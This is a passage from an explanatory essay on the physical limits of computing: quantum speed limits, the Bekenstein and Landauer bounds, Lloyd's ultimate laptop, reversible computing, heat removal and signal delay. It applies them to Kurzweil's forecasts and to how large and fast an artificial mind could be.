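cos *x* + (2/π) sin *x* ≥ 1 − 2*x*/π.

We set *x* = *E*ₙ*t*/ħ, multiply the inequality by *p*ₙ and sum over all the levels. The left-hand side becomes a combination of the real and imaginary parts of *S*, which is zero whenever *S* is. The right-hand side becomes 1 − 2*Et*/(πħ). When *S* is zero, the inequality therefore requires *t* to be at least πħ/(2*E*), which equals *h*/(4*E*).

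A system can therefore take at most 2*E*/(πħ) steps per second, and it reaches this rate only by alternating between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a long sequence of new states runs at half the rate, 2*E*/*h*, or about 3 × 10³³ steps per second for each joule. For one kilogram, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second for two states and 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ for a long sequence, compared with 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ from Bremermann's earlier bound, *c*²/*h*. The newer bound replaced Bremermann's because it has a proof, though its values are only two to four times as large.

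*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only a very restricted class of states can reach this limit. A system that has some chance of being in each of its possible states, as anything warm does, never reaches the limit exactly.

A more serious objection is that a computation may not need an orthogonal state at every step. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Stephen Jordan (2017) designed a quantum computer with an internal clock that records which step the computation has reached. The clock's state is a wave spread over many steps at once, about as wide as the whole computation, with idle steps before and after to make room for it. As the wave moves, each state overlaps heavily with the previous one, and the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states however many operations it carries out. The whole computation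 takes roughly as long as the minimum time to flip a single bit at that energy. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the operations still happen in the right order.

Jordan concluded that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. A limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, repeats this point. Jordan's clock uses about one quantum bit for each step, so a long computation needs a large machine.

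### The Bekenstein bound

If matter could hold unlimited information, a single particle would be enough to store a library, since its exact position would have infinitely many decimal places. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that this is impossible. A system with total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* holds at most

*I* ≤ 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits.

His argument uses entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in and can be converted directly into bits. Black holes also have entropy, in proportion to their surface area. When a box falls into a black hole, the box's entropy disappears from the outside world. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy never falls, so the hole's entropy must rise by at least as much. A hole of radius *r* that absorbs energy *E* gains 4π*rE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits of entropy. The smallest hole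 that can absorb the box has a radius of about *R*, so the box cannot have held much more than 4π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits. A more careful analysis replaces 4π with 2π. Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound within quantum field theory in 2008.

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Since *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ states, the sphere has a finite number of distinguishable states, a number with about 5 × 10⁴¹ digits. Adding energy raises the bound only until the contents collapse into a black hole. In a litre this happens at about seven times the mass of the Earth, and the memory is then about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, the most that any arrangement of matter in that volume could hold.

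This rules out reading (a), at least for knowledge stored in a region of finite size. It also means that an isolated computer following fixed rules must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd considered a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is *mc*² = 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, and putting this into 2*E*/(πħ) gives 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This total doesn't depend on the computer's design, because if a thousand logic gates share the energy equally, each runs a thousand times slower than a single gate with all the energy would.

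Lloyd calculated the memory from the entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy would have if it filled the litre as thermal radiation, rather than from the Bekenstein bound, which only a black hole reaches. The radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin and an entropy, 4*E*/3*T*, of 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, gives 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. The calculation includes only photons, but even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

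If the laptop uses all its memory, each bit flips about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. This figure also allows a rough check of Jordan's objection. With 2 × 10³¹ bits in a litre, neighbouring bits are about 4 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, a distance light crosses in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. If every operation needs a signal between neighbours, the laptop can perform at most about 2 × 10⁵¹ operations per second, only three or four times Lloyd's figure. Limits on density and signal speed can therefore produce a similar ceiling without the Margolus-Levitin bound.

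All the laptop's mass would have to become usable energy, as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases. In every process physicists have observed, the number of protons and neutrons minus the number of their antiparticles stays the same, which prevents ordinary matter from turning entirely into radiation. Lloyd set this rule aside on the ground that black holes break it when they form and evaporate. The container would have to withstand about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, over a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. The operator would also need to know and control the exact state of something that looks from outside like a thermonuclear explosion.

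Errors are also a problem, because correcting one means erasing a bit, which releases heat. The laptop can only get rid of erroneous bits through its surface, and Lloyd calculated that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, would have to flow through the machine, replacing all its energy in less than a nanosecond. He took this as a reason to run any such computer below the maximum speed.

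Lloyd also estimated how fast matter that stays cold could compute. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the logic at about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, the total is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

### The black-hole computer

A signal takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, and in that time each bit can flip about 10¹⁰ times. Distant parts must therefore do nearly all their work without exchanging signals. This suits a parallel computation, which splits into many independent pieces, but not a serial one, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

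Shrinking the computer shortens the time signals take to cross it. Lloyd considered the limiting case, in which a one-kilogram computer is compressed into a black hole with a radius of 1.485 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Its total speed is still 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because its energy hasn't changed, but its memory falls to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five million gigabytes. Each bit flips in about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, and a signal can travel around the hole in less time than that. Every bit can in effect communicate with every other during a single operation, so the computation is fully serial.

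Compression therefore reduces memory and increases serial speed without changing the total number of operations. At everyday densities, serial speed has a much lower limit. Bremermann's paper includes a result by his colleague W. W. Bledsoe, who combined the 1962 conjecture with the speed of light. Bledsoe found that fetching an item from memory takes at least about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in any material less than 20 times as dense as water. A serial machine made of such material is limited to about 10²⁰ steps per second, however large its total capacity.

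Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute. The result would have to come out in the radiation that black holes emit as they evaporate, and physicists need a theory of quantum gravity to determine whether it does. A one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and complete at most about 10³² operations, which Lloyd's cold matter could do in ten nanoseconds. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) argues that Lloyd extended the theorem incorrectly to systems with strong gravity. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) calculated that exactly half of a black hole's energy is available for computing.

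### How many doublings are left

A present-day AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI systems use, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of hardware. The table shows how many times that rate could double before reaching each limit.

| Ceiling for one kilogram | Operations per second | Doublings, or years at one a year | Years at one doubling every two years |
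|---|---|---|---|
| Cold matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 83 | 166 |
| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 117 | 233 |
| Margolus-Levitin bound, long sequence | 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ | 118 | 235 |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 119 | 237 |

Yearly doubling would therefore end within about 120 years, even if engineers overcame every practical obstacle. If Lloyd's figure were a thousand times too low, doubling would last only ten more years. Reading (b) therefore fails for the computing speed of any fixed amount of matter, and further growth would require more matter.

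The starting point is uncertain because the accelerator figure counts floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with many digits, while the physical bounds count changes to single bits. One floating-point operation takes hundreds or thousands of these changes. If it takes a thousand, the accelerator already performs 10¹⁸ bit operations per second and has 109 doublings left instead of 119. The same ambiguity affects older comparisons. Lloyd put the computers of his time at 10¹⁰ operations per second and estimated that Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, would take 250 years to reach the physical limit. *Going to digital extremes*, a Science News article about his work, gave 10¹³ for the best chips.

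### Kurzweil's use of the limits

Kurzweil uses the same physics to argue that computing has plenty of room to grow. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that "there are limits but they're not very limiting". His chapter on the limits of computation in *The Singularity Is Near* adopts Lloyd's figure of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for the ultimate laptop. Assuming 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each brain and ten billion people, he equates this with the computing power of five trillion trillion human civilisations. He also estimates that a cold one-kilogram computer could reach 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. In the book's epilogue, available online as *SingularityisNear Epilogue*, he puts that at 10¹⁶ times the power of all human brains together.

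For the 2045 prediction, he is right about the speed limit. The prediction implies about 6.5 × 10³⁴ calculations per second. If each calculation were a single bit operation, 7 milligrams of cold matter running at Lloyd's rate could perform them. If each took a thousand bit operations, 7 grams would be needed. Even the higher version of Kurzweil's end-of-century forecast, nearly 10⁵⁰ calculations per second, would take about ten million tonnes of such matter at one bit operation per calculation, roughly the mass of two Great Pyramids. Neither forecast exceeds the physical bounds on computing speed, so these bounds don't refute reading (c).

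Kurzweil goes further and expects technology to come very close to the ultimate limits. He reasons that a civilisation with 10⁴² calculations per second per kilogram would use its intelligence to reach 10⁴³, then 10⁴⁴, and so on. His chapter leaves out the technical problems of getting from 10⁴² to 10⁵⁰, which are the problems that make the ultimate laptop look unbuildable. Lloyd wrote that there is no guarantee anyone will attain these limits, and that some of the extreme cases may be impossible.

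Existing quantum computers run at the Margolus-Levitin rate, but only for the small amount of energy in the interactions that carry out the logic. The rest of the machine's energy is in its mass and computes nothing. Conventional chips fall well short even by that measure because, as Reilly and Lloyd point out, each logical operation moves millions of electrons. They also argue that any real computer needs a steady supply of fresh, error-free bits to correct its mistakes. The total number of bits needed grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however low the error rate.

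The bounds also count every change of state, whether or not it computes anything useful. Kurzweil's example is a one-kilogram rock, whose atoms go through about 10⁴² changes per second. Someone could drop the rock to find how long an object takes to fall from a given height, so Kurzweil generously credits it with one useful calculation per second. By the same reckoning, the human brain uses about one part in 10²⁶ of what its atoms could do. How much of this physical capacity anyone can use depends on engineering that doesn't exist yet.

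## Energy and heat

The bounds on computing speed leave room for Kurzweil's forecasts, but they don't account for heat. A computer must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, for each bit it erases, however well engineers build it. This amount is tiny, but a computer erasing bits at the speed of Lloyd's ultimate laptop would give off at least as much heat as thousands of Suns.

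### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the limit in 1961. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives it for the simplest possible memory, a particle that can sit in either of two wells, the left standing for 0 and the right for 1.

If the two positions are equally likely, the memory has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where Boltzmann's constant *k* is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the memory to 0 puts the particle in the left well, whichever side it started on. Only one state is then possible, so the memory's entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. They do so by absorbing heat, and at temperature *T* an amount of heat *Q* adds *Q*/*T* to their entropy. Therefore

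*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2,

which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

Erasing a bit releases heat because it merges two states into one, and most logic gates also merge states. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. With random inputs, two bits of information go in and 0.81 of a bit comes out. A gate that discards its inputs must therefore release at least 1.19 times the Landauer limit for one bit.

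Leo Szilard's 1929 thought experiment shows why a better memory design wouldn't lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A box at temperature *T* contains a single molecule. A device inserts a partition, records which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition like a piston. This yields up to *kT* ln 2 of work, drawn from the heat of the surroundings. The box is then back in its initial state, but the device still holds one bit. If the device could erase that bit using less than *kT* ln 2 of work, repeating the cycle would turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids.

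Both arguments assume that the second law applies to a memory made of a single particle. Some physicists and philosophers have disputed the principle for decades, so experiments matter more here than they usually do for a consequence of the second law.

### Experimental tests

The heat from erasing one bit is too small to measure directly, so experimenters calculate it from the movement of the particle that stores the bit. The first test, published in *Nature* in 2012 and later described in full by Bérut and colleagues, used a silica bead two micrometres across, in water, as the memory. A laser that jumped rapidly between two points held the bead in one of two wells. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water to push the bead into the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure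 gave 0.72 *kT*, compared with a theoretical value of 0.693 *kT*.

The bead sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising, so at most about 95 per cent of the erasures succeeded, and the team averaged the heat over only those runs that ended in the right well. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem. Their camera located a bead every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as if it sat in one of two wells separated by a much higher barrier. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* of work. In a control experiment, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but didn't tilt the wells, so the bead could end up on either side. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT*. The control is the stronger evidence for Landauer's explanation, because the two procedures differ only in whether they merge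 the states.

The limit applies to the average heat per erasure. In both experiments, some individual erasures released less than *kT* ln 2 because random kicks from the water pushed the bead in the right direction.

Other groups have tested the limit with different kinds of memory. Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, found that the energy needed to switch a tiny magnet was consistent with the limit. IEEE Spectrum, in *zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing*, reported the energy as about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is twice the limit, but the difference is within the experiment's uncertainty. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, review further tests with a trapped ion, nuclear spins and superconducting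 circuits, none of which broke the limit. In one experiment, a vibrating micromechanical lever came close to the limit in 100 milliseconds, while earlier memories had needed about 30 seconds. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, confirmed a more general form of the principle in an ultracold gas, though their experiment didn't involve erasing a bit.

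Physicists built most of these memories for the experiments. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested a silicon version of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, at 300 kelvin. They counted single electrons moving on and off the cell. The cell never reached the Landauer limit, however slowly they erased it.

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge and has only one energy well. Once the transistor opens, the charge returns to a single resting level and its energy becomes heat, in the same amount whether this happens quickly or slowly. Storing the two values further apart makes errors rarer but releases more heat. At one setting, formulas from Shimizu and colleagues give about one failed erasure in 700 and about 4.3 *kT* of heat, or six times the Landauer limit. They expect the same constraint in much of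 modern electronics, because most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

### What a power supply can pay for

At 300 kelvin, one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures per second. All the sunlight reaching the Earth could power at most about 6 × 10³⁷ per second, and the Sun's whole output about 10⁴⁷.

At the Landauer limit, a gigawatt could run the equivalent of 35 trillion brains, using Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain and assuming one erasure per calculation. If each calculation took a thousand erasures, it could still run 35 billion, several times the number of people alive. So the limit doesn't refute reading (c), the claim that machines will far surpass humans before growth levels off.

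Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit constrains Kurzweil's specific forecasts much more tightly than the speed bounds do. The table shows the power each forecast would require at 300 kelvin if every calculation erased one bit, alongside Lloyd's two estimates for one kilogram of matter.

| Computation | Operations per second | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 | 6.5 × 10³⁴ | 190 terawatts |
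| One kilogram of cold matter | 10⁴⁰ | 165 times all sunlight reaching Earth |
| Kurzweil's end-of-century forecast, higher version | 6.5 × 10⁴⁹ | about 500 Suns |
| Ultimate laptop, one kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | about 4,000 Suns |

The ultimate laptop would use up the energy in its entire mass in less than a tenth of a trillionth of a second, assuming it erases bits at room temperature. The actual time would be even shorter, because the laptop's own temperature is about 600 million kelvin, and erasing a bit at that temperature takes two million times as much energy.

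The 190 terawatts for the 2045 forecast are about ten times the power humanity now uses from all sources. At a thousand erasures per calculation, the forecast would need slightly more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. If the computers were on the ground, the planet would have to warm by tens of degrees to radiate that much extra heat into space. The forecast could still come true with fewer erasures or with computers in orbit, but making today's kind of computer as efficient as physics allows and building more of them would not be enough.

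On Earth, cooling a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy it needs per bit. At 3 kelvin the computer itself can release a hundredth as much heat per bit as at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator must then pump that heat out into the warmer surroundings. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule from 3 kelvin to 300, which brings the total back to *kT* ln 2 at 300 kelvin.

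A machine in deep space could radiate its heat into surroundings at about 3 kelvin. The Sun's whole output would then power at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ erasures per second, only a fifth of the higher end-of-century forecast. Cold surfaces also radiate very little, so the machine would need an enormous area. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, analyzed a shell that surrounds the Sun, runs on its light and cools itself only by radiating. He calculated that the best temperature for it is 6 kelvin, which requires a shell about 150 times as wide as Neptune's orbit. He considered that far too large to be practical.

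### How far chips are from the limit

Estimates of the energy computers use per operation range from about a thousand to about a billion times the Landauer limit, mainly because people count different things as an operation. Jun and colleagues put the lowest energy for a single elementary switch in 2014 at about 1,000 *kT*, or some 1,400 times the limit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that modern computers use a billion times the limit, but that figure has been quoted since at least 2012.

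A current AI accelerator draws roughly a kilowatt and performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, so each operation uses about 10⁻¹² joules, or about 350 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. If an operation takes a thousand changes to single bits, the gap per bit is about 350,000 times. This gap is much wider than for a single switch because much of the energy goes into moving data along wires and in and out of memory.

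A factor of 350,000 is about 18 doublings. At one doubling every two years, energy efficiency would reach the limit in about 37 years, while computing speed per kilogram would take more than 200 years to reach Lloyd's bound. Heat would therefore end exponential growth first for a computer that has a fixed power supply and erases a bit at each step.

Conventional chips would have to stop sooner because they need reliable signals. The chance that thermal noise flips a bit falls as exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the energy barrier that protects the bit. To keep that chance to one in 10²⁰, the barrier must be at least 46 *kT*. A circuit that turns that much energy into heat every time a signal changes uses 66 times the Landauer limit, which leaves about 12 doublings instead of 18. To get the other six, engineers would have to recover most of the signal's energy.

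### Why cooling limits size

A larger computer makes heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. Suppose that a sphere of radius *R* produces *P* watts in each cubic metre. The total heat is (4/3)π*R*³*P*, and a surface at temperature *T* can radiate at most 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. The two are equal when

*R* = 3σ*T*⁴/*P*.

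A sphere cooled only by radiation can stay below a temperature *T* only up to a certain radius, which depends on its power density. The essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this limit to planet-sized computers. It uses 3,600 kelvin as the highest temperature any material made of molecules could survive. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, about the power density of a processor chip, the largest possible sphere has a radius of 29 centimetres. At the lower power density of a human brain, the radius is 2 kilometres.

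Few machines would work while white-hot. Sandberg suggests a limit of about 1,000 kelvin, and because the radius depends on the fourth power of the temperature, the two maximum radii shrink to 1.7 millimetres and 12 metres. In empty space, a sphere with the brain's power density could stay at body temperature only if its radius were no more than 11 centimetres, which is not much bigger than a head.

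Pumping coolant through the machine helps, but the pipes take up space. Each new layer must include pipes to carry away the heat from everything beneath it, so in a big machine the useful volume grows only with the square of the radius. The essay's example is a sphere one kilometre in radius, built from a proposed type of circuit that gives off about 62 kilowatts per cubic metre. By its formula, computing hardware could fill only about half a per cent of the volume, and pipes would take up the rest.

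Sandberg points out that a sphere is also the worst shape for losing heat. Designers could spread the hardware out in thin sheets, or attach radiators much larger than the computer. Cooling therefore limits how much computing can happen close together, not the total amount. But signals take longer to travel between the parts of a more spread-out machine.

### Reversible computing

The main objection to limits based on heat is that a computer doesn't have to erase information. The Landauer limit applies only to steps that merge states. If each output of a step comes from exactly one input, the step is logically reversible, and the second law sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

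Reversible gates can replace ordinary ones. The Fredkin gate, for example, has three inputs and swaps the second and third if the first is 1. To compute *a* AND *b*, the machine feeds in *a*, *b* and 0. The third output is then 1 only if *a* and *b* are both 1. The gate loses no information, because passing all three outputs through it again restores the inputs.

But these leftover outputs pile up, and clearing them would be erasure. Charles Bennett, who also worked at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. The machine computes the answer while keeping a record of every step, then copies the answer into blank memory, which merges no states. It then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns the record to its blank state and leaves only the input and the answer. If the machine later erases the answer, the energy required depends on the answer's length, not on how many steps it took to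 find.

Experiments support the principle for single operations. One example is the control run by Jun and colleagues, at 0.05 *kT*. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes another, in which charge moved slowly across a resistor without erasing any known information, and the loss was far below *kT* ln 2. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* cites a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 *kT*. It lost only 0.01 *kT*, about a seventieth of the Landauer limit, so the apparatus recovered nearly all of the bit's energy. These experiments operated on one bit at a time, so they don't show that a whole processor could do the same.

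Such a processor is hard to build. Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of billiard balls, in which a ball stands for 1, a missing ball stands for 0, and collisions carry out the logic operations. With perfect collisions, it would lose no energy. But tiny errors in the balls' paths grow exponentially with the number of collisions, and correcting them is irreversible.

Bennett's alternative, the Brownian computer, uses thermal noise. Its parts jiggle at random, so the computation wanders backwards and forwards, with a slight push towards the end. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that he was wrong to call this thermodynamically reversible. A computation that starts at a known step and can end up at any of *n* steps gains at least *k* ln *n* of entropy, like a gas spreading through a row of *n* chambers.

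Reversible computing produces some entropy, but very little. For *n* = 10²⁰ steps, *k* ln *n* is 46*k* for the entire computation, whereas erasing one bit at each step would produce about 7 × 10¹⁹ *k*. Driving the computation fast enough to finish in a reasonable time produces more than 46*k*, so the main drawback of reversible computing is that it is slow.

In Jun and colleagues' experiment, the heat above the theoretical minimum was proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the duration of the cycle, and was about the same with and without erasure. At 15 seconds per cycle, their control procedure, which erases nothing, would dissipate around 1.5 *kT*, more than the Landauer limit. The heat falls below the limit only when a cycle takes longer than about half a minute. The same trade-off between speed and heat applies to smaller and faster devices, but on much shorter time scales.

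If the heat per operation is proportional to speed, a machine can keep the same total output with a hundredth of the heat by using a hundred times as many parts, each running at a hundredth of the speed. The Jupiter-brain essay applies this on a very large scale. When its proposed circuits run at full speed, the largest sphere that can cool by radiation alone has a radius of 470 metres. At 3 per cent of full speed, they give off a thousandth of the heat, so the radius can grow to 470 kilometres. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total, but it needs a billion times as much matter, and every step takes 32 times as long. This would suit a civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible from its energy, but it suits an intelligence explosion less well, because that depends on machines thinking faster.

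The memory requirement is more manageable. Recording every step would take far too much memory, but the machine can store occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. Sandberg cites a result that the running time need only increase by a constant factor, while the memory grows by a factor of *t*ᵃ for a computation of *t* steps, where the exponent *a* can be as small as the designer likes. With *a* = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, a computation of 10²⁰ steps would need about 100 times the memory.

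Error correction can't be reversible, because it turns many possible wrong states into one right one. The energy it uses depends on how often errors happen. According to Sandberg, a molecular bond can provide an energy barrier of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 300 kelvin that is 24 *kT*, so thermal noise would flip roughly one bit in 30 billion, and the Landauer limit would apply only to correcting those bits. Cosmic rays and faulty parts would add to the energy use. So would any information the machine takes in from the outside world, since it can't run the outside world backwards to remove that information.

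Kurzweil's cold one-kilogram computer, which would perform 10⁴² calculations per second, relies on reversible computing. If each calculation erased a bit at 300 kelvin, the machine would give off about 17,000 times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. With one erasure for every 30 billion calculations, it would still give off about 100 gigawatts. But errors become exponentially rarer as the temperature falls, and cooling the machine to about 170 kelvin would reduce the power needed to correct them to around a kilowatt.

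Speed is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's estimate. Each atom in the kilogram would have to switch about 10¹⁷ times a second, a hundred times faster than Lloyd thought cold matter could switch. Reversible operations release little heat only when they run well below the hardware's top speed, but Kurzweil's estimate requires the atoms to switch this fast and still release little heat.

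## Signal delay and the size of a fast mind

Spreading a computer out makes it easier to cool, but signals then take longer to pass between its parts, because no signal can travel faster than light (about 300,000 kilometres per second). A faster machine could do more work in the time it spends waiting for each signal. Some critics of planet-sized artificial minds conclude that a mind cannot be both very large and very fast.

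Engineers can do little to make signals faster. Sandberg (2018) wrote in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that communication has essentially reached its physical limit. Optical fibres carry signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, and radio waves travel at nearly full speed. Signals in fibre could become at most about 1.4 times as fast, while processors could still become many orders of magnitude faster. As processors speed up, the same delay spans more processing steps.

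### How long the parts must wait

Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives two formulas for a spherical machine of radius *R* whose signals travel in straight lines at the speed of light, *c*. The longest delay, between opposite sides of the sphere, is

2*R*/*c*,

and the average delay between two randomly chosen points inside it is

36*R*/(35*c*),

which is slightly more than half the longest. The table applies both formulas to three sizes of machine and converts the delays into cycles of a one-gigahertz processor, which takes one step every nanosecond. The last column shows how long the longest delay would seem to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human.

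| Sphere | Longest delay | Average delay | Cycles at 1 GHz (longest / average) | Longest delay to a millionfold faster mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm across | 1.0 nanosecond | 0.51 nanoseconds | 1 / 0.5 | 1 millisecond |
| Earth-sized | 42.5 milliseconds | 21.9 milliseconds | 42.5 million / 21.9 million | 12 hours |
| Jupiter-sized | 0.47 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 466 million / 240 million | 5.4 days |

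Whether a delay matters depends on how much the machine could do in the meantime, so Sandberg divides the delay by the time one processing step takes. In the human brain, signals take between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds to arrive, and a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, which gives a ratio between 0.1 and 10. The ratio is about 0.3 in a microprocessor and over 40 million in the Earth-sized machine running at one gigahertz.

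Measured in seconds, the delays in the Earth-sized machine are no worse than those in a brain, because nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres per second, three million times slower than light. A planet-sized machine that took 25 steps per second could send a signal from one side to the other in about one step. Delay becomes a problem only when the machine is fast as well as large. To keep the longest delay within one step of duration *t*, the radius must be less than *ct*/2, or half that if the sender needs a reply. For nanosecond steps, the limit is 15 centimetres, or 7.5 centimetres with a reply. For steps a million times shorter, the whole machine would have to be smaller than most bacteria.

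Counting delays in processor cycles can exaggerate the problem, because clock speed is not thinking speed, a point made in the title of the online post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. If one thought took a million cycles of a one-gigahertz processor, or a millisecond, a signal would cross the Earth-sized machine in the time of about 42 thoughts.

### Which computations suffer

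As with Lloyd's laptop, delay slows a serial computation much more than a parallel one. Sandberg's example of a parallel computation is adding up a trillion numbers. One processor needs about a trillion steps, but a trillion processors can add the numbers in pairs, keep adding the sums in pairs, and finish in 40 rounds. His serial example is calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity, where extra processors help very little. A computation cannot finish faster than its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, however many processors it uses.

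When each step of a computation needs the result of the last, signal delay adds time to every step. One processor running at one gigahertz would complete a trillion such steps in about 17 minutes. If each result had to travel an average distance through an Earth-sized machine before the next step could begin, the same computation would take nearly 700 years. But if the trillion steps were independent, the machine could send them to a trillion processors and have all the results back in about a tenth of a second.

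Delay therefore limits how much of a large machine can contribute to a quick decision, but not the total number of operations per second the machine can perform. In a nanosecond, a point inside a block of diamond can receive signals from about 2 × 10²⁸ atoms. In a femtosecond, a millionth of that time, it can receive signals from only about 20 billion. At one bit per atom, which Sandberg considers a likely limit for ordinary matter, a computation that has to finish in a femtosecond can draw on about 2.5 gigabytes.

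### Small and fast, or large and slow

The human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg (1999) used this to estimate that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays began to slow it down. Light covers that distance in a tenth of a second. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster has a thousandth of the time for each exchange, so it can be only a thousandth as wide. The table extends Sandberg's estimate to faster minds and compares their volume with that of a human brain, taken as 1.4 litres.

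| Speed relative to a human | Greatest width | Volume in human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 3 km | 10¹³ |
| 1 million | 30 m | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 3 cm | one hundredth |

Each tenfold increase in a mind's speed reduces its greatest possible volume a thousandfold if it is to stay as closely coordinated, relative to its speed, as a person is. A mind a million times faster than a human could still have ten million times the volume of a brain. It would have to be smaller than a brain only above a speed-up of about 200 million. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* considers a 10,000-fold speed-up possible with existing transistors, even if they needed a thousand operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse. A mind that fast could fill a site three kilometres wide.

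Jupiter is almost five times as wide as Sandberg's limit for a mind at human speed. A mind the size of Jupiter, coordinated as closely as a human one, would have to think at about a fifth of human speed.

Sandberg's 1999 paper still includes three designs for very large machines with enormous internal delays. One, called Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, made of processing nodes a third of a millimetre wide. A node is small enough for a signal to cross it in one switching time, about a picosecond, but a signal between two distant nodes takes about 40 billion switching times. In another design, a swarm of devices orbits the Sun at the Earth's distance, and messages between distant nodes take an average of 11 minutes. Both machines would be more like a society of computers than a single processor.

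The AI researcher Jacob Cannell drew a more restrictive conclusion in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011), arguing that what matters is how fast light seems to move to the mind itself. To a mind running a million times faster than a human, light covers 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of a jet airliner. A request to a distant website would take a subjective day or two to arrive. At a billion times human speed, Cannell wrote, the core of a mind that makes integrated decisions from one body of knowledge would have to fit into a box the size of a desktop computer.

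His figures for the billionfold case are ten times too large. Light would cover 30 centimetres per subjective second, not 300, so the core would have to be even smaller than he thought if its parts needed to exchange signals several times per subjective second. The correction strengthens his case against planet-sized minds at that speed. But his argument depends on the mind running as fast as its hardware allows and needing all its knowledge at once, and a designer could relax either condition.

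### Whether delay breaks minds and cultures apart

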